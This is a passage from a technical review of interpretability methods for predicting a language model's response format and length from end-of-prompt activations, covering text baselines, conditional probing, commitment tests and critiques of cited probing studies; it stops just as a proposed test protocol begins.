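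If the probe recovers the opening word but not the format, this probe found no sign of the format in the state. If it does recover the format, the result is harder to interpret, because opening words and formats are correlated. If 80% of responses that begin "Sure" become lists and 80% that begin "Python" become prose, a probe that detects only the first word can predict the format of these responses with 80% accuracy.

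The remedy is to compare responses with the same opening. Imagine 500 responses that all begin "Sure, here are three ways", of which 300 continue with numbered steps, 150 with bullets and 50 with headed sections. Always guessing numbered steps would be right 60% of the time, and knowing the next token wouldn't help, since it is the same in every response. A probe with 62% accuracy would barely beat that baseline, while 85% would mean that the end-of-prompt state carries information about a format several tokens away.

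The probe could still be relying on next-token probabilities, since the state encodes them for all possible tokens, including those the model doesn't write. For example, "1." may have been almost as likely as "Sure" in the responses that became numbered steps. A stricter baseline would receive the probabilities of the 20 or so most likely first tokens, and the experiment would measure how much the activation adds, as in conditional probing. Giving the baseline every logit would defeat the purpose, because the vocabulary is much larger than the activation vector, so the full set of logits generally contains almost everything in the final-layer state.

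Responses with two formats allow a closer copy of the original experiment. Some answers to programming questions start with a one-line code block and continue with a long bulleted list. Just before the opening fence, the next format is a code block and the dominant format is a list. One probe can predict the next format and another the dominant format, both from the same activation. The format version of the emission gap is the difference between their scores, each measured above its own baseline. A large positive gap would suggest that ordinary format probes at such positions mostly detect the next symbol.

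### A test of commitment

Even a format probe that passes these controls shows only that information about the format is present early. Whether the model has committed to that format depends on what it would do, which researchers can test without a probe.

The test begins by resampling at the temperature of interest, since greedy decoding hides how close the alternatives were. Small samples are not enough, because even 20 lists out of 20 are still compatible with a true list probability of 0.86. We need 59 lists out of 59 to be 95% confident that the probability exceeds 0.95, and a prompt with a true probability of 0.99 would pass that test only 55% of the time. Allowing up to four exceptions in 200 responses gives at least as much confidence, and the same prompt would pass about 95% of the time.

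The second part is rewording the prompt. *When Stability Fails* (2026) studied language models that select genes from experimental data. Their outputs were highly stable across repeated runs of one prompt but changed when the researchers used a similar prompt with different wording. The two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the change may have been appropriate. A format test should use changes that give no reason for a different layout, such as adding "please" to "Give me tips for a job interview" or removing the full stop. "List some tips" would not qualify, because the word "list" suggests a layout. It is best to choose the rewordings before seeing any responses.

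If R(x) is the set containing the prompt x and its rewordings, and f* is the most common format for x, a simple score is

c(x) = min over x′ in R(x) of p(f* | x′)

Suppose the original interview prompt leads to a list with probability 0.99, and two rewordings give 0.98 and 0.62. The score is 0.62, so the model was not committed to a list, even though it would almost always answer the original wording with one.

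Asking the model which format it will use doesn't show whether it has already settled on one, because a model can name a choice when asked without having made it earlier. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had chat models act as the host who picks a secret word. Partway through the game, they split the conversation into copies. They asked the model to reveal the word in one copy, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the clues. Standard chat models failed to consistently confirm one word and reject the rest.

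Resampling can also locate the point at which a format becomes settled. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, start from one response and, at each position t, substitute other likely tokens w and sample new continuations. The distribution of outcomes at that position is

oₜ = Σ_w p(w | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · oₜ,w

where oₜ,w is the distribution of outcomes after token w. In GPT-3.5, they found single tokens, including punctuation marks, that sharply changed the likely final answer. If the outcome is a format, the punctuation after "Sure, here are three ways" is an obvious place to look, since a colon invites a list more than a full stop does. Numbered steps might have a probability of 0.60 at the end of the prompt and 0.98 after the colon. The model would then have settled the format during the lead-in, and the ceiling for a probe at the end of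 that prompt would be 60%.

This takes millions of tokens per response for reasoning problems, according to Zur and colleagues. It should take fewer for formats because sampling can stop at the first formatting token, although confirming that a response is prose requires generating all of it.

A probe becomes useful again once such a test has supplied the labels. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) took this approach to answers in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence, made it answer immediately, and looked for the sentence that produced the largest jump in confidence. As a check on one model, they altered 20% of the numbers in the reasoning up to that sentence, and the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they altered numbers only in later sentences, it stayed the same in 95%. They then trained probes to tell from the activations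 whether the model had no answer yet, a temporary one or its final one. A format study could likewise use resampling and rewording to label each prompt as committed or uncommitted, then train a probe to predict that label from the end-of-prompt state.

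## Reading the coming response's structure at the end of the prompt

No published study appears to have trained a probe on a model's free choice among lists, code blocks, tables, headed sections and prose. Of the two closest studies, Ashok and May's *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) probed for formats, but its prompts told the model which one to use. The other, Dong, Zhou and colleagues' *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), probed for response length and the number of reasoning steps, which the model had more freedom to vary, but not for format.

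### Whether the model will follow a required format

Ashok and May gave Llama-3.1-8B questions from Natural Questions, MS MARCO and TriviaQA and specified the layout of the answer. One task required exactly three numbered points. The other required JSON, a notation for structured data, with one field for a short answer and another for a list of the entities involved. They labelled each response a success or a failure and trained a linear probe to predict the label from the output of layer 18 of 32 at the last prompt token. Their sample prompts have no chat template. The JSON prompt gives a worked question and answer, then a new question, and ends with "Answer:", so the probe uses that layer's output at the colon.

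The instruction is the same within each collection, so the probe can succeed only by detecting whatever distinguishes a question that leads to three points from one that leads to two or four.

But the labels don't separate one format from another. If the prompt asks for three numbered points, a response with four is a failure, although both are numbered lists. JSON with a missing field gets the same failure label as a paragraph of prose. The probe predicts compliance, and the abstract of the later conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* accurately calls the errors "instruction-following failures". Even from a perfect score, we could not tell whether the model would have written a list or a paragraph if the prompt had left the layout open.

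### A probe that can decline to answer

Ashok and May let the probe answer only when it was confident. They took the idea from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out examples to decide which of a classifier's outputs to trust. For a probe with two labels and a target of 90%, the standard method works like this:

1. Take 999 validation prompts that played no part in training. For each, compute s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A high s means a bad prediction.
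2. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest, because (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900. Suppose it is 0.35.
3. For a new prompt, keep every label with a score of at most 0.35, which means a probability of at least 0.65.

The labels that remain include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average. This holds if the validation prompts and the new prompt are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with random draws from one source. Two labels can't both have a probability of 0.65, so the probe in this example gives one label or none. If it gives none, it defers, and the outcome is unknown until the model writes the response.

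An empty set never contains the correct label, so the 90% guarantee leaves room for deferring on at most 10% of prompts. Ashok and May's probes deferred far more often than that, because the experiments used a different rule. It picks the lowest threshold q that satisfies

(validation prompts with max(ŷ) ≥ q and a correct prediction) / (validation prompts with max(ŷ) ≥ q) ≥ α

where ŷ is the probe's vector of probabilities and α is 0.9. Here is an invented example with 1,000 validation prompts:

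| Threshold q | Prompts answered | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 780 | 78% |
| 0.7 | 600 | 510 | 85% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 95 | 95% |

Of these four thresholds, 0.8 is the lowest that reaches the 90% target. On new prompts, the probe answers when the higher of its two probabilities is at least 0.8 and defers otherwise. If no threshold reaches the target, it defers on every prompt. Its two performance measures are coverage, the share of prompts it answers, and consistency, the share of those answers that match what the model went on to do.

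The standard guarantee does not apply to this rule. Searching for the lowest threshold that reaches 90% consistency on the validation prompts tends to select one that reached it partly by luck, so consistency on new prompts can be lower.

On the JSON task, the probe made predictions for more than 8% of prompts in two of the three question collections, with a consistency of at least 84%, and made none in the third. The three-point task was easier to predict. For comparison, probes for refusals made predictions for over 15% of prompts in one set of unanswerable and answerable questions, 44% in another, and 83% in a set of malicious and harmless requests, with a consistency above 90%.

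Whether 84% is a good score depends on how often the model complied, since always predicting "success" would do just as well if the compliance rate were also 84%. Compliance can be much rarer. In *The Format Tax* (2026), six models followed the format in the prompt 55.7% of the time, and 92.2% when the decoding software blocked tokens that would break it. If the compliance rate were near 55.7%, a consistency of 84% would be a clear improvement on guessing.

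The format tests also don't control for the next token. A JSON response normally opens with a brace, and a list of three points can open with "1.", so the format may begin at the first token of the response. If the model is about to write an ordinary word instead, it has probably already failed to produce the requested format, and the probe may be detecting this upcoming token. A more informative test would keep only the responses that open with a brace and measure whether the probe can predict which of them will be valid JSON.

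### Late prompt tokens and long responses

Ashok and May trained probes at every token of the new question to see when information about the outcome becomes readable. They used CosmoQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and trained the probes to predict the answer the model would give after writing an explanation. In the first quarter of the question, the probes performed close to chance. Consistency then rose steadily and jumped at the final tokens. The early probes were slightly more confident than the later ones, even though they were wrong more often.

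This finding may not transfer to response formats. In the sample multiple-choice prompts, the answer options come after the question, so a probe on the early tokens must predict a choice between options the model has not yet processed. A request such as "Compare Python and JavaScript" suggests a table from its first word, so a probe might be able to read the format earlier.

A jump at the end of the prompt also does not show when the model commits to a choice. Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice* that an activation recorded before the output may still come after a hidden commitment.

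Ashok and May also report that their probes do worse when the model writes a longer response, but the correlation between consistency and output length was only −0.061, which accounts for about 0.4% of the variation. Input length had almost no relation to consistency (−0.004). These results give little reason to expect a format probe to fail on long, heavily formatted responses.

In a comparison of Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, the larger models were easier to probe. Early layers gave poor results. The best layers were sometimes in the middle and sometimes late, depending on the task and dataset, so there is no general reason to choose layer 18. Fewer than 1,000 training examples were often enough, so a format study may not need to generate and label many responses.

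The probes could not predict at all whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, and Ashok and May suggested that a linear probe can't find information the model doesn't have. But in the later *No Answer Needed*, linear probes trained on trivia questions predicted whether models of 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer correctly. They also worked on other factual datasets, though less well on mathematical reasoning. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for a predictor given only the prompt's length. The result for the collection on which the JSON probe never answered also calls for caution, since a different layer or more data might have changed it.

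### Length and number of steps

Dong and colleagues probed for six properties of a response. They trained on one dataset for each property, then tested the probes on prompts from a second one:

| Property | Training dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | UltraChat | AlpacaEval |
| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K | MATH |
| Animal introduced into a story | TinyStories | ROCStories |
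| Multiple-choice answer, after an explanation | CommonsenseQA | SocialIQA |
| Whether the answer is correct | MedMCQA | ARC-Challenge |
| Whether the model's stance on a claim matches the truth | CREAK | FEVER |

They call length and number of steps *structure attributes*. Probes for the other four attributes, which concern content or correctness, beat random guessing in all models. The eight models were the base and tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B.

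For length and steps, the study reports correlations between the probe's predictions and the true values. The Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if the probe puts the responses in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one. The tuned models gave these results:

| Model | Length, UltraChat | Length, AlpacaEval | Steps, GSM8K | Steps, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
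| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

The base models scored lower on length, between 0.41 and 0.64 on UltraChat.

The probes recover some information about length that carries over to the second dataset. But the correlations drop by 0.16 to 0.33 there, so part of the original score depended on the kinds of prompt in the training data.

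A high rank correlation doesn't require accurate predictions. A probe that always predicts half the true length has a Spearman correlation of 1 but gets every value wrong, which R² would penalise. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the predictions and true values follow a straight line, reveals some of these errors. For steps on MATH, it was 0.55 for Qwen2 and between 0.12 and 0.28 for the other three tuned models. Those three probes ranked problems by number of steps to some extent, but predicted the counts poorly.

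#### Choosing among 352 probes

Dong and colleagues tried probes with eleven hidden-layer sizes, from 1 to 1,024 units, on every layer. In a 32-layer model, that makes 352 combinations for each property. They report the test scores of the best combination, averaged over three random seeds. They split the data into training, validation and test sets, which suggests that they chose the best combination by its validation score, but they don't state this.

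If the probe was instead chosen by its test score, the results are somewhat too high. The effect on these correlations would be small, because with 1,000 test prompts the best of 352 useless probes would typically reach a correlation of about 0.09, far below 0.84. The effect could matter more for small differences between models.

#### States from the middle of a response

The study presents its probes as tests of what a model encodes before it writes. According to the appendix, however, the data also include responses that the researchers cut off at random points. For these, they used the activations at the cutoff and updated the labels to match, so the label for reasoning steps is the number of steps remaining. They kept each original response and its shortened versions in the same data split, so no probe was trained on one and tested on the other.

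The main scores therefore seem to mix end-of-prompt states with states from partway through a response, where the model has more information. *How Much is Left?* separates them by training one length probe on only the last prompt position. Because the study sampled its responses, this probe estimates a typical length for the prompt rather than the length of a particular response.

#### Openings that give the answer away

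Dong and colleagues discuss the risk that a probe detects only the next token. Suppose a prompt in English or French asks for yes or no in the same language. A probe could tell "oui" or "non" from "yes" or "no" just by detecting the language of the opening word. To rule out such shortcuts, they define planning as encoding a distant property that does not follow from the next token. They asked for an explanation before each multiple-choice answer and discarded stories that named an animal in the first two words.

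These safeguards don't cover length. The tuned models receive the UltraChat prompts without any added instruction, and a response that opens with a heading sign will probably be longer than one that opens with "Yes". A probe could use this difference to predict length without any information about the rest of the response.

The study also has no text baseline for length, so it is unclear how much the probes predict beyond what the wording of the request does. Sion found that a text baseline can far outperform a probe in a different setting, small symbolic worlds. There, a probe for the path that a model had not chosen scored 0.020, while a predictor given the text and the model's visible choice scored 0.195.

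### Layers, model size and self-estimates

The response's length and number of steps were hard to read in the early layers, easiest in the middle layers and somewhat harder again in the last ones. This is modest evidence that the probes detect more than the next token, which should be most readable in the final layer, where the model has to predict it. The probes could still be detecting breadcrumbs, because a feature that helps to predict the opening word may also correlate with length.

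Small probes were enough, since scores for the two structural properties stopped improving at about 16 hidden units. Scores stopped improving at about 32 units for story characters and multiple-choice answers, and at about 8 for correctness.

*LARFT* (2026), a paper on training models to follow length instructions, reports that the final length becomes readable around layer 10. Its probe used the first generated token rather than the last token of the prompt. This difference may not matter much for length, but a format probe at that position would be useless for many responses, because the token can already be a heading sign or a code fence. When a prompt specifies a length, a probe may also just recover the number in the instruction.

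Dong and colleagues compared ten tuned models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within a family, probes predicted length and story characters better in larger models, but there was no consistent relation with size across families. The result within families agrees with Ashok and May's. Both results may partly reflect the method, because larger models usually have wider activation vectors, which give a probe more dimensions to use, and more layers from which to pick the best.

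Dong and colleagues also prompted the models to estimate the length of their own answers in tokens, then compared each estimate with the length of the answer from a separate run. Base models did no better than random guessing. Tuned models did only slightly better and were much less accurate than the probes. The researchers conclude that the activations contain more information about the coming response than the models can report.

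The comparison favours the probe, which learns from many labelled examples how activations map onto token counts, while the tuned models got no examples. A model might have usable information about whether an answer will be long but be unable to express it in tokens, a unit people rarely use in writing. Asking for "short", "medium" or "long" would be a fairer test. Asking about formats avoids the problem of units because "table" and "list" are ordinary words, but it still changes the prompt.

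### How far ahead the information reaches

In another experiment, Dong and colleagues applied their probes at regular intervals through the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again toward the end. They interpret this as an initial plan, then local word-by-word writing, then a return to clarity as the text accumulates. They measured this pattern only for story characters and the correctness of answers, so it is unknown whether length, steps or format would follow it.

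Other evidence suggests that look-ahead can be short. *ParaScopes* (2025) gave Gemma-2-9B pairs of paragraphs on different topics and generated text from its activations at single tokens around the break between them. Averaged over 20 examples, this text significantly resembled the second paragraph only from the line break onward.

The length results show that a coarse property can be read hundreds of tokens before the response ends. But the topic of the next paragraph is also a coarse property, and it appears late. This suggests probing for format at the line break after a lead-in as well as at the end of the prompt.

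### From length and steps to format

Response length and format are related, so a probe trained to predict one may succeed by detecting the other. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 responses, 500 are short (400 prose, 100 lists) and 500 are long (150 prose, 350 lists). Always guessing "prose" is right 55% of the time, while guessing "prose" for short responses and "list" for long ones is right 75% of the time. A format probe with 75% accuracy on these responses may have detected only length.

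A length probe can also use information about format. If the end-of-prompt state encodes that a list of ten tips is coming, the probe can use that to predict a long response. Dong and colleagues' results are compatible with this, but they are equally compatible with a state that encodes a length of about 300 tokens and not whether the response will be a table or four paragraphs.

In a text-diffusion model, the length of a response can become predictable before its words do. Such a model fills in all the positions of a response together over several passes, instead of writing from left to right. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes one that estimated its response length from the probability that each position would hold only padding. In one case it predicted the final length of 50 tokens quite accurately while the wording was still uncertain. Chat models that write one token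 at a time may work differently, but the example shows why a length score can't substitute for a format score.

Dong and colleagues counted reasoning steps in responses that all had the same layout. Numbered steps are one of the six formats, but the models were told to use them, in a "step-by-step solution" starting with "Step 1:". The count was of these markers, and responses with more than eight steps were left out. Only the number of steps varied, and a probe could predict that from the difficulty of the problem.

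A model's activations can also encode its progress through a solution, whether it writes the solution as numbered steps or as plain paragraphs. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) describes probes trained to identify the current step in responses with "Step" markers. Without retraining, their accuracy at the best layer stayed above 0.82 on free-form responses, including those with no such markers. A probe for the number of steps may therefore recover this information and reveal nothing about layout.

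A format study can control for length by comparing responses of similar length, for example those between 200 and 250 tokens. It could also adapt a method from *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, which removes the effect of prompt length from the activations. For response length T, the researcher would fit

hⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼT + rⱼ

to each dimension j of the activation, using the training data, and train the format probe on the remainders rⱼ. This removes only the linear effect of length. If lists are common at medium lengths and rare among very short and very long responses, some information about length could still help the probe, so the comparison at similar lengths is the safer test.

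## How much the words of the prompt already reveal

The words "Python" and "function" in "Write a Python function that reverses a string" are enough to predict a code block. A program can make this prediction from the prompt's text alone. A probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt may do no better than that program, because those activations also carry information about the prompt's words.

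To measure how well the prompt's words alone predict the format, researchers train a text baseline on the same prompts and labels as the probe, often logistic regression on TF-IDF features. TF-IDF counts how often each word occurs in the prompt and scales down the counts of words that occur in many prompts, so "Python" counts for more than "the". The classifier then learns a weight for each word and format.

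The words of a text reveal some properties much better than others. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF alone reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, both of which have a distinctive vocabulary. For sentiment, a method that used activations reached 0.97 and beat TF-IDF by 13 points. Single words in a prompt probably also predict code blocks well, but the choice between a table and a bulleted list may be harder to predict from them.

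Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared each probe with the strongest of four baselines built from features of the prompt. On 784 factual questions, a probe for whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly beat its strongest baseline by only 2.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between test sets. A probe that separated upcoming refusals from wrong answers beat its strongest baseline by 7.4 points for the same model and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B, but the 2.2-point margin for Llama 3.2 3B was inconclusive. Refusal is more similar to format than correctness is, because refusing is a choice about the kind of response. However, refusals tend to open with the same few words, so the probe may be detecting the next token.

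A probe that only matches the text baseline provides no evidence of anything beyond what a word count can predict. The model may still have decided on a format, as with the Python request, where it will almost certainly write a code block.

A probe can also score below the baseline and still have something to add. Hewitt and colleagues describe a representation that encodes only the exceptions to what the words suggest. For formats, the activations might mark the few Python questions that get a prose answer and contain nothing else about format. A probe on these activations would do badly by itself, but it would correct the text baseline exactly where that baseline fails. Conditional probing therefore trains one predictor on the text features B and another on B together with the activations h:

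gain = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

Perf is the score on held-out data, and 0 is a vector of zeros that replaces the activations. Hewitt and colleagues compared the two methods in a case study of RoBERTa, an earlier language model. Simple subtraction of scores suggested that information about parts of speech faded in later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word itself had faded.

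The text baseline needs enough training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the TF-IDF classifier for toxicity had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A probe often needs fewer examples because the model has already extracted some of the relevant features from the text, so a small training set makes the activations look more informative than they are.

### Six points out of 33

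Suppose a researcher tests a format probe on 1,000 held-out prompts and gets these invented results:

| Predictor | Accuracy | Gain over majority |
|---|---|---|
| Always "prose" | 55% | 0 points |
| Text baseline | 82% | 27 points |
| Probe | 88% | 33 points |

The probe's accuracy is 33 points higher than that of always guessing the majority class. The baseline that uses only the prompt's text achieves 27 of those points, or 82% of the gain. (Its accuracy is also 82%, by coincidence.) The activations therefore add 6 points to what the text already provides, though comparing the probe only with the majority class would credit them with all 33.

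The uncertainty in that 6-point difference depends on the prompts where only one of the two predictors is right. If the probe alone is right on 80 prompts and the text baseline alone on 20, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.1 to 7.9 points. With the same proportions on 100 prompts, it runs from −0.1 to 12.1, so the probe might have no advantage. Kazei adds that picking the best of 29 layers slightly favours the probe, even against the best of four baselines, so a margin of one or two points is weak evidence that the probe is better.

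If repeated sampling puts the accuracy ceiling at 94%, the probe can improve on the text baseline by at most 12 points, and it improves on it by 6.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) report a real case with similar proportions in *Structured but Silent*. They sorted requests into eight equally common classes by what a model would need to fulfil them: outside information, further processing, or an action such as making a booking. Probes at the last prompt token identified the class in 92.5% to 94.8% of test requests across four models, compared with 83.3% to 86.0% for three text baselines. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best text baseline achieved 90% of the probe's gain over guessing.

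Choo and colleagues then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One asks for a number of cables and already states it, but mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests a search of live inventory. On these requests, the probes were right 58% to 62% of the time and the text baselines 36% to 39%, so the probes evidently had information beyond the words that the baselines used. But the probes' accuracy also fell by more than 30 percentage points, so they relied partly on the same cues. The labels describe the request, not what the model does, so the study doesn't show that a probe can predict a model's choice.

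A similar test for formats could ask "What was the function of the Roman Senate?", which contains "function" but doesn't call for code.

### Perfect accuracy without a clear meaning

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* what can go wrong when the examples for each label come from a different source. They asked whether Qwen3-14B has distinct internal states for three types of reasoning, using 250 questions per type: deduction from LogiQA 2.0, induction from ARC-Challenge, and abduction (picking the best explanation for some observations) from αNLI. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last input token identified the type with 100% accuracy.

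The benchmarks also differ in vocabulary, subject and layout, and any of these differences would be enough for a perfect score. "Task format" in the title refers to such features of the question, not the format of the response. When Sahoo and colleagues trained a probe to identify the benchmark instead, it necessarily also reached 100%, because the two sets of labels differ only in name.

In one of several tests of what the probe was using, Sahoo and colleagues removed αNLI, which offers two answer options where the other two benchmarks offer four. The probe still separated the remaining questions almost perfectly, so it didn't depend on the number of options. A classifier given only that number scored 33.3%, which they describe as evidence that the number of options is an exploitable feature. But 33.3% is what guessing among three benchmarks gives. The number of options identifies every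 αNLI question and leaves an even guess between the other two benchmarks, so a working classifier should reach about 67%.

Their main evidence comes from residualisation, the subtraction method described earlier for response length. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict the activations from the benchmark, the number of options and the response length, then subtracted those predictions. A new probe on the remainders was about 33.5% accurate, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

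That conclusion is too strong. Benchmark and reasoning type correspond one to one in this data, so subtracting what the benchmark predicts also removes the average difference between the reasoning types. A linear probe would drop to about chance even if the model represented deduction differently from other types of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal, and they leave a version without the benchmark variable to future work. Their experiment does show that the perfect score isn't enough to determine whether the probe detects reasoning type or benchmark.

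They also ran a causal test on up to 15 questions that the model had answered incorrectly. During generation, they added the difference between the average activations for two reasoning types. The model then answered 40.0% of these questions correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size. With five random directions doing at least as well as the targeted one, the p-value is

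p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) ≈ 0.286

So there is no good evidence that the direction has a special effect, but 15 questions are too few to rule one out.

A format study would repeat this mistake if the prompts for each format came from a different website. No later correction can fully repair such data, so the prompts have to come from several sources, each with prompts that lead to several formats. Sahoo and colleagues recommend always reporting how well a probe predicts the source.

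### Prompt length and word frequencies

Text features can predict a property of the response even when all the prompts come from one source. *How Much is Left?* tested this for response length, using Llama-3.1-8B and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Predictor | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Median length for every prompt | 58.7 |
| Ridge regression on prompt length | 52.4 |
| Ridge regression on TF-IDF features | 52.0 |
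| Ridge regression on both | 50.5 |
| Linear probe on the last prompt token | 42.3 |

The full text baseline reduces the error by 8.2 tokens and the probe reduces it by 16.4, so the text accounts for half the probe's gain. This result comes from one model on one kind of problem. The words might account for more in a collection that mixed maths with trivia and coding, because they would also reveal the type of task.

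Some of the remaining error comes from random sampling. The study drew ten new responses to each test problem and predicted the length of each one from the median of the other nine, and the average error was still 34.8 tokens. The probe achieves 69% of the reduction in error from 58.7 to 34.8 tokens, and the text baseline achieves 34%.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, derive this limit mathematically. If the lengths of a model's responses to a prompt x follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ(x), no prediction made from the prompt can have an expected error below

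σ(x) · √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 σ(x)

The average squared error has two parts:

E[(Y − ŷ)²] = E[σ²(x)] + E[(μ(x) − ŷ)²]

where Y is the actual length, ŷ the prediction and μ(x) the mean length for the prompt. The σ² term comes from sampling, and a better predictor can reduce only the other term.

Shi and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to generate 200 responses to each of 300 prompts, because estimating the standard deviation to within 10% takes at least 193. The lowest possible average error in predicting response length was 129.5 tokens, and the best of ten predictors reached 168.1. Elaborate designs did no better than a simple network on the last token's activations. All ten predictors used activations, so the study doesn't show how well the text alone would do. But the same limit applies to a text baseline, which also uses only the prompt. If a text baseline comes close to that limit, activations can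 add almost nothing.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* uses residualisation more convincingly than Sahoo and colleagues do, because the variable it removes, prompt length, is different from the label its probe predicts. In each of 50 random splits, it fits the correction on the training tasks only, so the test tasks don't influence it. Removing the linear effect of prompt length lowers the probe's AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.842. Three nonlinear models of prompt length did no better than the original length baseline, which had an AUROC of 0.657.

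Length alone scores 0.157 above chance, but removing it lowers the probe's score by only 0.039, because other information in the activations predicts the same successes and failures.

The study doesn't control for the words of the prompt. A programming task that mentions "shortest path" may be harder than one that mentions "vowels", whatever its length, and a TF-IDF baseline could use that. Residualising against thousands of word counts would be risky with only 444 tasks, because an ordinary regression with more words than tasks can reproduce the training activations exactly and leave the probe nothing to learn from. Conditional probing avoids this problem because it leaves the activations unchanged.

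### Untrained models and random labels

Another baseline replaces the model with an untrained copy. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025) uses this baseline in a study of text genre. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote texts in response to 669 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo divided them into passages and labelled each as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code. The researchers fed the passages to Mistral-7B, averaged the activations over each passage and trained probes to predict the label. The best macro-F1 was 0.98 on these passages and 0.71 on CORE, an existing collection of web texts with eight overlapping categories.

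These probes classified text that was already in the input. A passage of code contains brackets and keywords, so a probe can recognise it without information about what the model will write next. Even a perfect genre probe would not show that the format of an upcoming response is readable.

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues trained the same probes on a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights, and these did worse. The researchers conclude that the original probes don't rely on spurious correlations, but that doesn't follow. An untrained model still gives each token its own vector, so the average over a passage depends on the words in it, much like a rough word count. Training could make the same vocabulary cues easier to read, and the probes would then improve without detecting anything beyond vocabulary. A TF-IDF baseline would have tested this, but the paper doesn't report one.

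An untrained network can be a hard baseline to beat. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated a small network with two hidden quantities to recover. When the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered them about as well from random features as from trained ones.

Random labels can show how much a probe memorises. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned a random output to each word in the vocabulary and trained probes to predict it. Because the outputs are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising the output for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as probes with hidden layers but more selective.

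Giving each prompt a random label wouldn't work as a control in a format study, because the test prompts are new and memorising the training labels wouldn't help. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls that adapt better. Its probes predict whether moving an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed, which is more likely for activations from early positions. One control gives all activations from the same position a single random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among the activations from each position.

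With topics in place of positions, a format study would have these two controls:

- Every prompt on a topic gets the same random format, say "table" for all cooking questions. A high score means that the probe can recognise topics.
- The real format labels are shuffled among the prompts on each topic. Cooking questions still lead to lists as often as before, but no longer the same questions. A probe trained on the real labels should beat this control if it can tell apart prompts on one topic.

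*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that random labels with this much structure make a trivial task, which memorisation alone can solve. A high score on the topic control may therefore mean only that topics are easy to decode, which is expected and doesn't invalidate the format probe. Neither control replaces a text baseline, since the prompt's words can also distinguish one cooking question from another.

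### Splits by topic and task

A random split puts near-copies of the same request in both the training and test data. If "Write a Python function that reverses a string" is in the training data and "Write a Python function that reverses a list" is in the test data, a correct prediction on the second shows little. Choo and colleagues grouped their requests into scenarios with one request from each class, and kept each scenario within a single split. They also reserved five subject areas entirely for testing.

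A probe tested on held-out topics can still rely on words in the prompt. It can learn from questions about phones that "compare" leads to a table, then apply this to questions about mortgages. To find out whether it has learned more than these word cues, a researcher also has to hold out whole tasks, such as comparing, explaining or planning.

Probes trained on a narrow task can fail badly elsewhere. *How Much is Left?* trained some probes for remaining length on prompts that asked the model to count to a given number. On other datasets, these probes beat a constant prediction in only 2 of 28 cases, while probes trained on ordinary questions did so in 29 of 44. The number in a counting prompt fixes the length of the response, so a probe could predict that length without learning anything more general. A format probe trained on prompts that make the format obvious would have the same weakness.

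The text baseline should use the same splits. Its vocabulary will often be less useful on a new topic, and a probe whose performance drops less than the baseline's has a real advantage.

### A protocol for a direct test

A direct test of format choice could combine these controls as follows. The numbers are suggestions, except where a source is named.

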